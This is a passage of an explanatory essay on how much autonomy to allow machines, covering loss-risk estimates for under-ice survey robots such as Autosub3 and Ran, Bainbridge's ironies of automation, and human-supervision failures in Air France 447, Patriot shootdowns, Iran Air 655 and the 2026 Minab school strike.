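The same faults were about twelve times as dangerous under an ice shelf as in open water, and some were very likely to cause the loss of the robot there. In one case, a loose line had wrapped around the propulsion motor and jammed it. The experts put the chance of losing a robot to that fault under the ice at over 80 percent.

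To turn these judgements into a forecast, the engineers adapted the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to plot how many patients survive over time. Here distance replaces time. The probability of surviving to distance r is

S(r) = the product of (1 − pᵢ / nᵢ) over every fault i that occurred at or before r

where pᵢ is the experts' probability that the fault would cause loss, and nᵢ is the number of cases in the record that had got at least that far. Suppose that 40 missions reached 5 km and one of them then had a fault with an 80 percent chance of causing loss. Survival falls to 1 − 0.8/40, or 98 percent. If 20 missions reached 20 km and one had a fault rated at 20 percent, survival falls by a further hundredth, to 97 percent. The ordinary version of the estimator allows only 0 or 1 for pᵢ, since a patient has either died or not. With no losses on record, it would have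 given Autosub3 a 100 percent chance of survival at any distance.

On the curve for ice shelves, survival dropped by about 10 percentage points in the first 30 km and by only 2 in the next 70, because many faults showed up early. If the vehicle spends its first 30 km in open water near the ship, most of those faults will appear where someone can retrieve it. Brito and Griffiths call this initial stretch the monitoring distance. A vehicle that survives it has about a 98 percent chance (0.88/0.90) of surviving the next 70 km under the ice.

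### Pine Island Glacier, 2009

The first campaign to go through the whole process was an expedition to Pine Island Glacier in West Antarctica, where scientists wanted to find out how warm water gets under the ice and melts it. The centre's director set a limit for each of four plans. The estimates, before any precautions, were far above all of them:

| Plan | Director's limit | Optimistic experts | Pessimistic experts | Monitoring distance needed |
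|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum missions, no sea ice | 10% | 26% | 56% | 28 km |
| Minimum missions, sea ice | 17% | 40% | 81% | 33 km |
| All missions, no sea ice | 20% | 53% | 86% | 43 km |
| All missions, sea ice | 23% | 64% | 96% | 48 km |

Even the strictest of these limits would be far too lax for an airliner, where the chance of a catastrophic failure must be no more than one in a billion per hour. The limits also rise with the amount of science to be gained, so the director was accepting more risk in return for more data.

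The team lowered the estimates in several ways. Engineers redesigned an actuator that had flooded during one mission, and they removed that mission's faults from the record. The monitoring distance accounted for much of the remaining reduction. The analysts also assumed that Autosub3 would complete ten 5 km missions without a fault. That assumption is harder to defend, because the vehicle had four faults in four missions during reliability trials in June 2008. The centre's experts gave one of those faults a 67 percent chance of causing loss under an ice shelf.

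Pine Island Bay turned out to be free of sea ice. After a test, Autosub3 completed three missions, each covering about 60 km beneath the glacier. On the next mission, its collision avoidance failed and it struck the ice 55 km inside the cavity. Its nose was damaged, but it returned to the meeting point in open water. It had also detected a ridge about 300 metres high on the seabed, and the scientists wanted two more missions to map it.

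Three of the centre's experts put the chance of losing the vehicle at 58 percent if the collision happened again. Brito and Griffiths included that fault in the model and estimated a risk of loss of about 5 percent for each of the new missions, or 9 percent for both, after 48 km of monitoring. The director agreed, and after another test both missions succeeded. In all, Autosub3 covered 510 km under the ice.

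The 5 percent figure looks too low. The survival curve that Brito and Griffiths published gives 5 percent for the stretch from 48 km to 100 km, but the plan was to travel about 100 km under the ice after the monitoring. For that distance, the curve gives about 8 percent per mission and 15 percent for the pair. The director had earlier accepted 20 percent for the full set and might well have accepted 15, but the process relied on one number, which needed to be calculated for the right distance.

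Autosub3's return is also weak evidence that the estimates were right. If the true risk of loss had been 20 percent, the vehicle would have returned from four campaigns in five, and even at the optimists' original 53 percent it would have returned from nearly half. The finding that faults tend to appear early is more robust, and it would justify a monitoring distance whatever the exact probabilities.

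### How far to trust the experts

Griffiths and Trembanis called the risk of loss a "trans-scientific" problem, one that can be stated in scientific terms but that science alone cannot solve in practice. They looked for loss records to calibrate the experts' estimates, but few of the records agreed. One manufacturer had built about 150 small survey robots and, as far as they could tell, none had been lost. Eight of the first ten Seagliders, a type of underwater glider, had been lost, and two of the next twelve. Loss rates can evidently differ greatly between a new design and a mature one, and expeditions under ice shelves often use vehicles that are nearly unique.

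The experts' estimates also differed, by a factor of about five under ice shelves and more than thirty in open water. The analysts sorted the experts into optimists and pessimists and ran the model separately for each group, but temperament explained only part of the disagreement. Brito and Chang (2018), in *On the Reliability of Experts' Assessments for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Risk*, give the example of a vehicle that loses its internal network near a coast. Some experts imagined it washing up on a beach and others hitting rocks. They were answering different questions, so an average of their answers would not describe the risk on either kind of coast.

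Brito and Chang also report that the optimistic model informed the decisions to deploy Autosub3 in 2009 and 2013, so it matters whether the optimists or the pessimists were right. They tried to find out using another vehicle, Nereid Under Ice. For a five-hour mission, the optimists' estimates implied an 18 percent chance of losing the vehicle, and the pessimists' implied 45 percent. Brito and Chang concluded that the pessimists had done better and that operators should rely on pessimists' estimates for early missions in extreme environments.

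Their own data suggest the opposite. They record 15 successful launches and recoveries out of 16, whereas the optimists' figure implies about 13 and the pessimists' about 9. The conclusion comes from an error in the statistical test, which used six successes instead of 15. Six is 16 multiplied by 0.38, the probability of getting exactly 15 successes. A result as good as 15 had about a 19 percent chance if the optimists were right and a 0.1 percent chance if the pessimists were. The record doesn't prove the optimists right either, since nine of the dives lasted about two hours or less and several only tested launch and recovery.

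A more basic criticism is that a list of technical faults leaves out the people who run the vehicle. *Fuzzy system dynamics risk analysis (FuSDRA) of autonomous underwater vehicle operations* (Loh, Brito and colleagues, 2019) modelled an Antarctic programme and included funding and team experience among the causes of loss. The simulated risk of loss fell from 29 percent in the early years to 21 percent, then rose again. The exact values mean little because they come from a model, but the pattern is plausible, and a fault log would not reveal it until too late. The Autosub2 inquiry had also blamed workmanship and management. New programmes have no fault log at all, so *A fuzzy-based risk assessment framework for autonomous underwater vehicle under-ice missions* (Loh and colleagues, 2019) uses experts' ratings in broad categories, which at least make it clear that the estimates are imprecise.

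### Rules for coming home

A robot under ice needs some autonomy to survive, because nobody can rescue it from its mistakes or faults. The rules for nupiri muka, a vehicle that the University of Tasmania sent under the Sørsdal glacier in Antarctica, show what kind of autonomy such a robot needs. Alden and Johnson, engineers at its manufacturer, International Submarine Engineering, describe these rules in *Exploring Under The ice (& Keeping your AUV in one piece)*.

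When something goes wrong, the vehicle has to choose a way out. Early in a mission, with few obstructions nearby, that can be simple. Deep inside an unmapped cavity, retracing its path may be safest even if a shorter route exists, because the old route has already proved passable. If a sensor fails, the vehicle switches to a backup or returns home, depending on how critical the sensor is. It also turns for home before its batteries run too low. A vehicle with a range of 400 km that keeps a fifth of its energy in reserve and has to retrace its path must turn round by 160 km.

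Each section of the mission also has a geographical boundary and a timer. These catch failures that nobody foresaw, because a vehicle that is lost, stuck or held back by a current will eventually run late or leave the boundary. The vehicle can then respond without knowing the cause.

Collision avoidance also had to change. In open water a robot can avoid an obstacle by rising and turning to starboard, but under a glacier it may hit the ice if it rises. The engineers fitted nupiri muka with a sonar that detects obstacles above, below and ahead, and the vehicle chooses its manoeuvre based on where the obstacle is.

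All of these decisions concern how the vehicle gets back, and each involves only a few options, which engineers can test in advance. None of them lets the robot change the mission's purpose. Alden and Johnson call "advanced autonomy" the main tool for keeping such vehicles safe. They have a product to sell, but it is hard to see what else could protect a vehicle once acoustic signals can't reach it.

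### Planned lines and chosen routes

Operators are much more reluctant to let a robot decide where to survey. The standard pattern is the lawnmower, in which the vehicle follows parallel lines back and forth. In 2022 the University of Gothenburg's vehicle Ran travelled more than 1,000 km back and forth under the Dotson Ice Shelf in 27 days and produced the first detailed maps of the underside of a glacier, according to the university's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*.

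A robot that follows parallel lines, known as a lawnmower pattern, passes over every square of the search area exactly once. *Autonomous Search for Sparsely Distributed Visual Phenomena through Environmental Context Modeling* (2026) compares this pattern with a robot that scores the eight squares around it from camera images and moves to the most promising one. That robot may never visit part of the area, and its operators cannot assume the unvisited part is empty.

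Letting a robot choose its route also distorts the statistics. If ten of a hundred squares of seabed have coral, a robot that follows promising signs might visit twenty squares and find eight of the ten. That is an excellent result if the aim is to find coral, but coral would appear in 40 percent of the robot's pictures and only 10 percent of the seabed. Correcting for that requires knowing exactly how the robot chose its squares. Comparisons over time are harder still. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration reports that Ran's team returned to Dotson in January 2024 to repeat its surveys and document what had changed. The vehicle had to cover the same ground to make that comparison.

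A known route also makes a robot easier to find if it doesn't return. In ten hours at 1.7 metres per second, a robot can travel 61 km, so if it was free to go anywhere, it could be anywhere in a circle of nearly 12,000 square kilometres. The team has only about 120 square kilometres to search if the robot was following a known line and strayed by at most a kilometre to either side. A fault can take a vehicle off its line, as happened in the Celtic Sea, but the line still gives the team a sensible place to start searching.

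Fixed lines have a weakness, though. An underwater robot cannot use satellite navigation, so its estimate of its position gets worse as it travels unless it can measure its distance from acoustic beacons. *Joint Optimization of Fleet Size, Localization Infrastructure, and Trajectories* (2026) points out that a vehicle on a lawnmower pattern does not react when this error grows. It continues through areas with few beacons, and its actual track drifts away from the planned lines. A vehicle that could detour for a better position fix might cover the area more accurately than one that kept to the planned lines.

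Better planning before launch can provide some of the benefit of autonomy. *Informative Path Planning with Guaranteed Estimation Uncertainty* (2026) describes a method that uses earlier measurements to compute a route that keeps the uncertainty of the finished map below a chosen level everywhere. The operators still know the route in advance. However, the guarantee depends on the vehicle following that route, and in a sea trial off Barbados the vehicle departed noticeably from the planned path while swimming half a metre below the surface.

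Letting a vehicle choose its own route helps most when the target moves or is tiny compared with the search area. *Onboard Visual Inference in an LRAUV* (Somers, 2025) describes work at the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute in which a robot used a camera and a neural network to count a gelatinous animal, *Nanomia septata*, while swimming up and down. When the counts peaked, the robot adjusted its upper and lower depth limits to stay among the animals, a method Somers tested in three field trials. The network could influence only the robot's depth, so a false detection would do little more than waste time.

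Hydrothermal vents, hot springs on the seabed, are a harder target. Their plumes can drift far from the source, and a robot can try to follow one back. In simulations for the University of Washington's *Autonomous Exploration of Deep Sea Hydrothermal Plumes* (2026), nearly 60 percent of runs ended within 200 metres of the vent. Many of the rest started in a misleading offshoot of the plume. That success rate may be good enough in open water, where a failed run wastes a day of ship time, but it would be a poor reason to go further under an ice shelf.

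People can also adapt the mission themselves. The National Deep Submergence Facility's *How to catch a plume* describes scientists on the ship checking readings from WHOI's untethered robot Sentry for signs of a plume during its dives. They can do this because an acoustic link can carry a few numbers, though not pictures. The team can also adapt between dives. In 2026 the Schmidt Ocean Institute's new untethered robot mapped nearly 147 square kilometres of Atlantic seafloor, which helped scientists locate two unknown vent fields for a tethered robot to investigate. Widdows (2026), in *AUV Mission Supports Discovery of Atlantic Hydrothermal Vent Fields*, reports that all this happened during one 35-day expedition. Where a ship can carry both robots, dividing the work this way sacrifices very little.

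Researchers have begun to include the risk of loss in the robot's own planning. In *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (2026), a simulated robot collects data at some points, can transmit it only at others, and has a small chance of being destroyed at every step. If that chance is one in a thousand and the nearest transmission point is 100 steps away, the robot has about a 10 percent chance of being destroyed on the way and losing all the data it carries. It has to learn when to stop collecting and deliver. Untethered vehicles face the same choice, but in the model the chance of destruction is the same whatever the robot does. The Autosub3 experts thought that the danger depended above all on where the vehicle was, and a planner for use under ice would need to take that into account.

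### ABE, Nereus and Ran

The best-documented losses of deep-sea vehicles mostly involve hardware failures, which suggests that poor decisions by robots are not a common cause of loss.

WHOI's Autonomous Benthic Explorer, or ABE, disappeared off Chile on 5 March 2010, just after reaching the seafloor on its 222nd dive. It followed a programmed course and could decide only how to avoid hitting the terrain. WHOI's *Pioneering Deep-Sea Robot Lost at Sea* (2010) reports that researchers on the ship suspected that one of the glass spheres that kept ABE buoyant had imploded. At 3,000 metres, one implosion would have burst all the other spheres, and it could have destroyed all of ABE's several independent systems for returning to the surface. Autonomy almost certainly had no part in the loss, although nobody can be sure without a wreck.

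Nereus could operate by itself or under remote control through an optical fibre. On its last expedition, to the Kermadec Trench off New Zealand in May 2014, the team used only remote control. They were watching five camera feeds from a depth of 9,990 metres when every screen went black. That alone was not alarming, because the fibre parted at the end of every dive and they expected the vehicle to drop its weights automatically and surface. Instead, pieces of it floated past the ship. Pratt (2014), in *R.I.P. Nereus*, attributes the implosion to one or more ceramic buoyancy spheres. Restricting the robot's autonomy would not have saved it, because a person was in control until the last second and could have done nothing.

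The underwater vehicle Ran went under the Dotson Ice Shelf in early 2024 and failed to appear at the meeting point. Searches with acoustic equipment, a helicopter and drones found nothing. According to the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, the team programmed Ran's routes in advance and had no continuous contact with it under the ice. They had also built up its missions in stages, starting near the seabed and outside the cavity. Nobody knows what went wrong. It could have been a broken part, a navigation error or a bad response to an obstacle. In the last two cases, the vehicle's decisions, or its inability to make better ones, would have contributed to the loss.

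Its replacement, Ran II, is due in the winter of 2026–27, paid for by insurance and a large donation. It will have the same capacity as Ran, with better navigation and "more robust decision support for emergencies", according to the University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*.

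## When does human supervision make an operation safer?

The people running Nereus had live video and full control, but could do nothing when it imploded. On an airliner or at a missile battery, a supervisor can usually intervene. Operators keep one there mainly because people notice problems that designers did not foresee, and because someone is then accountable for the outcome.

In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on duty when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. He judged the warning false and reported a malfunction, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm. Petrov didn't know that, but unlike the software, he could compare the warning with what he knew about nuclear strategy.

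Rescues by human supervisors are hard to count. When a pilot corrects a bad autopilot setting and lands on time, usually nobody investigates, so accident files cover supervisors' failures much better than their successes.

Accountability is a weaker argument that human supervision makes an operation safer. A commander who must answer for a strike has good reason to ask questions before approving it, but this only helps if the commander could have prevented the mistake. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a machine they barely controlled.

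A supervisor can also do harm by overruling a machine that was right. Suppose that a machine makes a wrong decision with probability p, and that its supervisor catches a fraction c of the wrong decisions and mistakenly overrules a fraction w of the right ones. Supervision reduces the number of errors only if

pc > (1 − p)w

If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 decisions and the supervisor catches half of those errors, the supervisor must overrule fewer than about one in 2,000 correct decisions to do more good than harm. If the machine is wrong only once in 100,000 decisions, the limit falls to about one in 200,000, so the supervisor of a more accurate machine must overrule correct decisions less often.

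This calculation gives all errors equal weight, but they are rarely equally bad. Recalling a survey robot unnecessarily wastes some ship time, so its operators can tolerate many false alarms. If a supervisor stops a Patriot from firing at a real missile, the people it is defending may die.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why people tend to supervise automation badly. She was a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Her argument has roughly these steps:

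1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator gets the arbitrary collection of tasks that remain, plus the job of watching the machine.
2. The operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, so the remaining work demands more skill than average.
3. Manual skill fades without use. Someone who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner, overcorrecting and then waiting to see what happens.
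4. Diagnosing a fault takes knowledge that people acquire by running the process and seeing the results. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute.
5. Diagnosis also takes an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to build one, but someone who has to take over at once must act without it.
6. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour.
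7. The computer has the job because it decides faster and takes more factors into account, so a person cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

Bainbridge concluded that automation leaves people with a task that only someone already in control could do. The most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may therefore require the most spending on training. She also expected the problem to get worse, because the first people to monitor automated plants had learned their skills by running plants manually, and their successors would not have that experience.

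In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge found problems with some obvious ways to make sure an automated system is monitored. An alarm can monitor the system, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Some of these steps are stronger than others. The half-hour limit comes from vigilance experiments, whose participants had less to do than a pilot in a cockpit. The claim that nobody can check the computer applies to fast control, but an operator has time to think over a decision such as whether to send a survey robot home. The argument is also mostly about what happens once automation fails, rather than how often it will fail. Airliners became much safer over the decades in which they became more automated. Automation can prevent more accidents than it causes even if it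 makes human takeovers go worse.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 cruising at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris. Without reliable speeds, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers dropped the protections that normally prevent a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The sensors recovered within about a minute, and holding the nose and engine power steady until then would probably have been enough. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

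French investigators found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying manually or handling unreliable speed readings at high altitude. The captain had been resting and reached the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft had already stalled. He had less than three minutes to understand the situation, whereas the plant operators Bainbridge described allowed at least fifteen minutes to understand theirs.

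The warnings made this harder. The stall warning once sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and no one in the cockpit mentioned it. It later stopped because the measured speed had fallen below 60 knots, which the software treated as an invalid reading. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid and the warning started again.

Other A330 crews had lost their speed readings in cruise and kept control, so the task was possible. But this time the autopilot disconnected immediately, at night, and two surprised pilots had to work out why. An automatic function that held the aircraft's pitch and power steady for a minute would have given them time to work it out.

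### Experiments on automation that fails

In a 2014 meta-analysis, researchers in Germany and the United States combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* uses alarms to illustrate these degrees. An alarm that names the specific problem is more automated than a general warning light, and one that also recommends a response is more automated still.

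The researchers ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people did with them, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 would mean that performance rose with every increase in automation, and −1 that it fell every time.

| Measure | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
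| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore helped during normal running but made things worse after a failure. The difference was much larger in six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose the action. The score for normal running rose to +0.68, and the score after a failure fell to −0.90. The second figure is only a rough guide because it rests on at most six experiments, but it makes sense that people who still choose the action have more reason to follow what is going on.

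The scores give the direction of an effect but not its size, so they cannot show whether the gains outweigh the losses. Most of the experiments used students, and none trained participants by deliberately exposing them to automation failures, although such training might have reduced the harm. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a complex workplace, where the behaviour of the whole system may be unpredictable.

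In one of the 18 experiments, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no assistance, nine had a display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a display that showed what to do about it. Both displays helped when they were right, but pilots given wrong information did worse than those with no assistance. Wrong instructions reduced performance more than wrong reports of where the ice was.

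*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) examined a similar division of work in attacking targets. In the partly automated version, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this version than under full automation. This suggests that keeping the final decision kept them more alert, although it does not show that they would have recognised a wrong target.

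In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly reluctant to take its advice, those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the result may not apply to officers. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on cars as also mixed, with only some studies showing that drivers look away from the road much more when the automation is on.

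### How long a veto takes

A veto prevents harm only if the supervisor notices the problem, understands it, decides and acts early enough for the command to take effect before the harm is irreversible. Suppose an alert operator needs 2 seconds to notice an alarm, 8 to understand it, 3 to decide and 1 to press a button, and the system takes 1 second to respond. The veto then takes 15 seconds, which is fairly quick for judging whether a radar track is friendly.

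| Situation | Time available | Time needed | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine gives 10 seconds' notice to an operator watching one screen | 10 s | 15 s | Exists only on paper |
| It gives 30 seconds' notice to the same operator | 30 s | 15 s | Works, with 15 seconds to spare |
| It gives 30 seconds' notice to an operator checking ten screens in turn | 30 s | 76 s on average | Works about one time in five |
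| An underwater robot 6 km away reports a rock 10 metres ahead | 6 s | 8 s for the signals alone | Exists only on paper |

The third row assumes that the operator spends 15 seconds on each screen and that no alarm points to the right one. On average, the operator then takes about a minute to reach the right screen. A good alarm would remove most of that delay, unless several alarms went off together.

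A machine that acts unless a person vetoes the action will go ahead when the time for a veto runs out, and the operation will still be recorded as supervised by a person.

Armed forces could give the supervisor more time, but they often adopt automation to save time. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) describes AI's military advantage partly as observing and deciding faster than the enemy. Reserving time for a veto gives up some of that advantage. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to ensure control as AI shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

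### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot crew that destroyed the British Tornado in March 2003 had about a minute, which was enough time for a veto by the budget above. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because of the way the aircraft was flying. The criteria for that class covered missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The system received no reply when it tried to identify the aircraft electronically, and the crew lacked the communications equipment to get the wider air picture.

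In training, the crew had also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats instead of learning to recognise false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

The crew had the authority to hold fire but no independent information that could have given them a reason to. They had only the machine's classification, which they had been trained to believe. More time would have helped mainly by allowing the machine to correct its classification.

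The F-18 was lost eleven days after the first accident, for a different reason. Commanders had added a human check by then, but the officer whose order led to the launch at a false missile track did not understand what the machine would do next.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigators later blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel.

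Several crew members remembered the aircraft descending and speeding up as it approached the ship, but the US Navy's inquiry found from the ship's recorded data that it was climbing along an ordinary airline route and transmitting a civilian code. The ship's computers had the correct altitude, but the displays did not directly show whether the aircraft was rising or falling, so someone had to compare successive readings during a gun battle. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The inquiry concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to distort what they saw.

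Telling operators to trust their equipment less might have helped the Patriot crew in 2003, who believed incorrect information from their system. It would not have helped the crew of the Vincennes, who misread correct data. It is also unclear whether an automatic system would have spared the airliner. The ship's data were correct, but a hostile fighter could also climb and transmit a civilian code, and someone would have had to write a rule for telling the two apart.

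### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during morning classes. According to Just Security, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room after the first hit, and the second missile hit that room. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to the American broadcaster KEYT.

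The immediate cause is fairly well supported. At least one American missile hit the school, according to the Associated Press (2026). Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile and says a US intelligence database still labelled the school as part of a military installation. Officers reportedly used this entry to produce the coordinates without checking it against current images, although they were expected to do so when the data were old, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The Washington Post (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that the preliminary inquiry found the United States at fault.

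None of this is an official public finding. KEYT reported that the inquiry sent its results to US Central Command in April, and an official said the later delay was due to the need to examine failures that went back years. The Pentagon had not published any findings by 26 November.

Accounts differ on why nobody caught the mistake and what part AI played in it. Palantir's Maven Smart System combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications, and proposed which units should strike and with what munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon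 review listed reliance on Palantir's system among the causes, along with old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed analysts who missed subtle changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Semafor added that AI would be unlikely to make such an error. That is doubtful, because in Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, while human analysts identified 84 percent. The software may have improved since then.

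Another account suggests that the system did give a warning. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained such alerts.

Most of these accounts could be true at the same time. If the database listed the school as a military building, software using it could recommend the school as a target, and an officer who checked the recommendation against the same database would approve it. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person's approval offered little protection without newer information.

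American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Unlike the Patriot crews, they did not have to make every check at that speed, because buildings do not move and analysts can examine them before a war begins. If checking a site against recent images takes half an hour, 63 analysts could check 1,000 sites in one eight-hour shift. If the press reports are right, the shortage of time at Minab was largely a matter of priorities. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine decides.

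### Making supervision work better

Bainbridge suggested keeping operators in practice by letting them run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or by giving them a simulator. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so for extreme situations she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

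In 2014 a team led by Stephen Casner of NASA tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots mostly scanned the instruments and handled the controls well, even though many rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Hand-flying in clear weather may therefore give pilots practice in the skills that need it least. Since the loss of Air France 447, the FAA has required airline training to include full stalls and unreliable speed readings, which is closer to what that crew lacked.

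Displays can help by showing the machine's level of confidence. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this with pilots using another icing aid. Pilots who saw its confidence updated from moment to moment had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability, and were more likely to reverse a response that was not working. Such a display helps only if the machine's confidence is accurate. The 2014 meta-analysis tested better displays in general and found no benefit, but reported that it had little power to detect one.

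Giving each supervisor fewer systems also helps. Suppose each drone needs a person's full attention a tenth of the time, at random moments. When a problem starts on one drone, the chance that at least one other drone already needs attention is 10 percent with two drones, 34 percent with five and 61 percent with ten. Real emergencies are worse, because bad weather or jamming can affect every drone at once. An operator who seems to have plenty of spare time on an average day can still be overloaded in an emergency.

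Bainbridge thought failures that develop within a few seconds required a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Automatic ground-collision avoidance is a successful example of machine authority, but its task is narrow and it has good information about the ground.

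Missile defence is harder because the machine also has to identify its target. People can still control the system beforehand by deciding when it may fire automatically and at what. Limiting automatic fire to ballistic missiles would protect most friendly aircraft, but it would not have saved the F-18, because the false track looked like a ballistic missile. Requiring a second, independent radar to confirm the track could have stopped that launch without relying on anyone to intervene in the last few seconds.

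## How do operators decide how much autonomy to allow?

Commanders who limit a Patriot's automatic fire to ballistic missiles are making a choice in advance, before anyone knows what will appear on the screen. Operators settle most questions about autonomy this way. Six factors recur, whether the machine is an airliner, a survey robot or a missile launcher:

| Factor | Reason to allow more freedom | Reason to allow less |
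|---|---|---|
| People at risk | None, or only people who accepted the risk | Passengers, passers-by, friendly aircrew |
| The vehicle | Cheap, with spares | Expensive or nearly unique |
| Undoing the action | A robot surveys the wrong patch of seabed and can go back | A missile hits the wrong aircraft |
| Time available | Too short for a person to act | Long enough for a person to check |
| The link | Often broken, so the machine has to cope alone | Reliable, so asking a person costs little |
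| Conditions | Close to those in the tests | New weather, terrain, traffic or enemy |

Operators have reason to allow more autonomy when time is short or the communication link is broken, even though nobody can then correct a mistake. Wide autonomy therefore does not always mean that operators trust the system. For example, the engineers behind the underwater vehicle nupiri muka let it choose its own way out from under a glacier because nobody could have guided it.

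### Weighing the gain against the expected loss

An operator who risks only equipment can turn part of the decision into a sum. Suppose an added freedom raises the probability of losing the vehicle from p₀ to p₁, and a loss would cost C. The freedom is worth allowing if its gain, G, satisfies

G > (p₁ − p₀) × C

In an invented example, a £2 million underwater robot has a 1 percent chance of being lost on each mission when it follows planned lines. Letting it choose its own route raises that to 4 percent, which costs the owner an extra £60,000 per mission on average. If the ship costs £40,000 a day, the owner should let the robot choose if that shortens the mission by two days, saving £80,000, but not if it saves only one day.

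Small changes can reverse the answer. Losing the robot might also cost a field season worth another £1 million, which would raise the expected cost to £90,000, more than the £80,000 gain. The probabilities are even less certain, since experts' estimates of the risk from Autosub3's faults differed about fivefold for missions under ice shelves. The calculation can still show the break-even point. With a gain of £80,000 and a loss of £2 million, the extra autonomy is worth allowing if it adds less than 4 percentage points of risk. Engineers may be able to agree on whether the added risk is below that limit even if they can't agree on its exact size.

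Deciding by average outcomes also suits an owner with many vehicles better than an owner with one. An institute whose whole programme depends on a single robot may sensibly refuse a risk that would be worth taking over a hundred missions.

### Why the sum fails when people may die

Governments put a money value on preventing a death when they judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost, and an operator could try to use the same calculation to decide how much autonomy to allow. Suppose the value is £10 million, and giving a delivery drone more freedom adds a one in 10,000 chance of killing a passer-by on each flight. The expected cost is £1,000 a flight. A company that earned an extra £1,500 a flight would pass this test, even though the added risk would kill about ten people, on average, over 100,000 flights.

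The arithmetic is correct, but it ignores who benefits and who is harmed. The robot's owner bears the loss and also gets the benefit. Passers-by get none of the profit and have no say, and under this rule a more profitable company could kill more of them. Regulators therefore set a limit on risk first, such as the one-in-a-billion limit for airliners. Operators may weigh costs and benefits only among the options within that limit, and may not exceed it however large the gain. Armed forces are a partial exception, because an official can formally accept a higher risk.

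### A drone over fields and over a town

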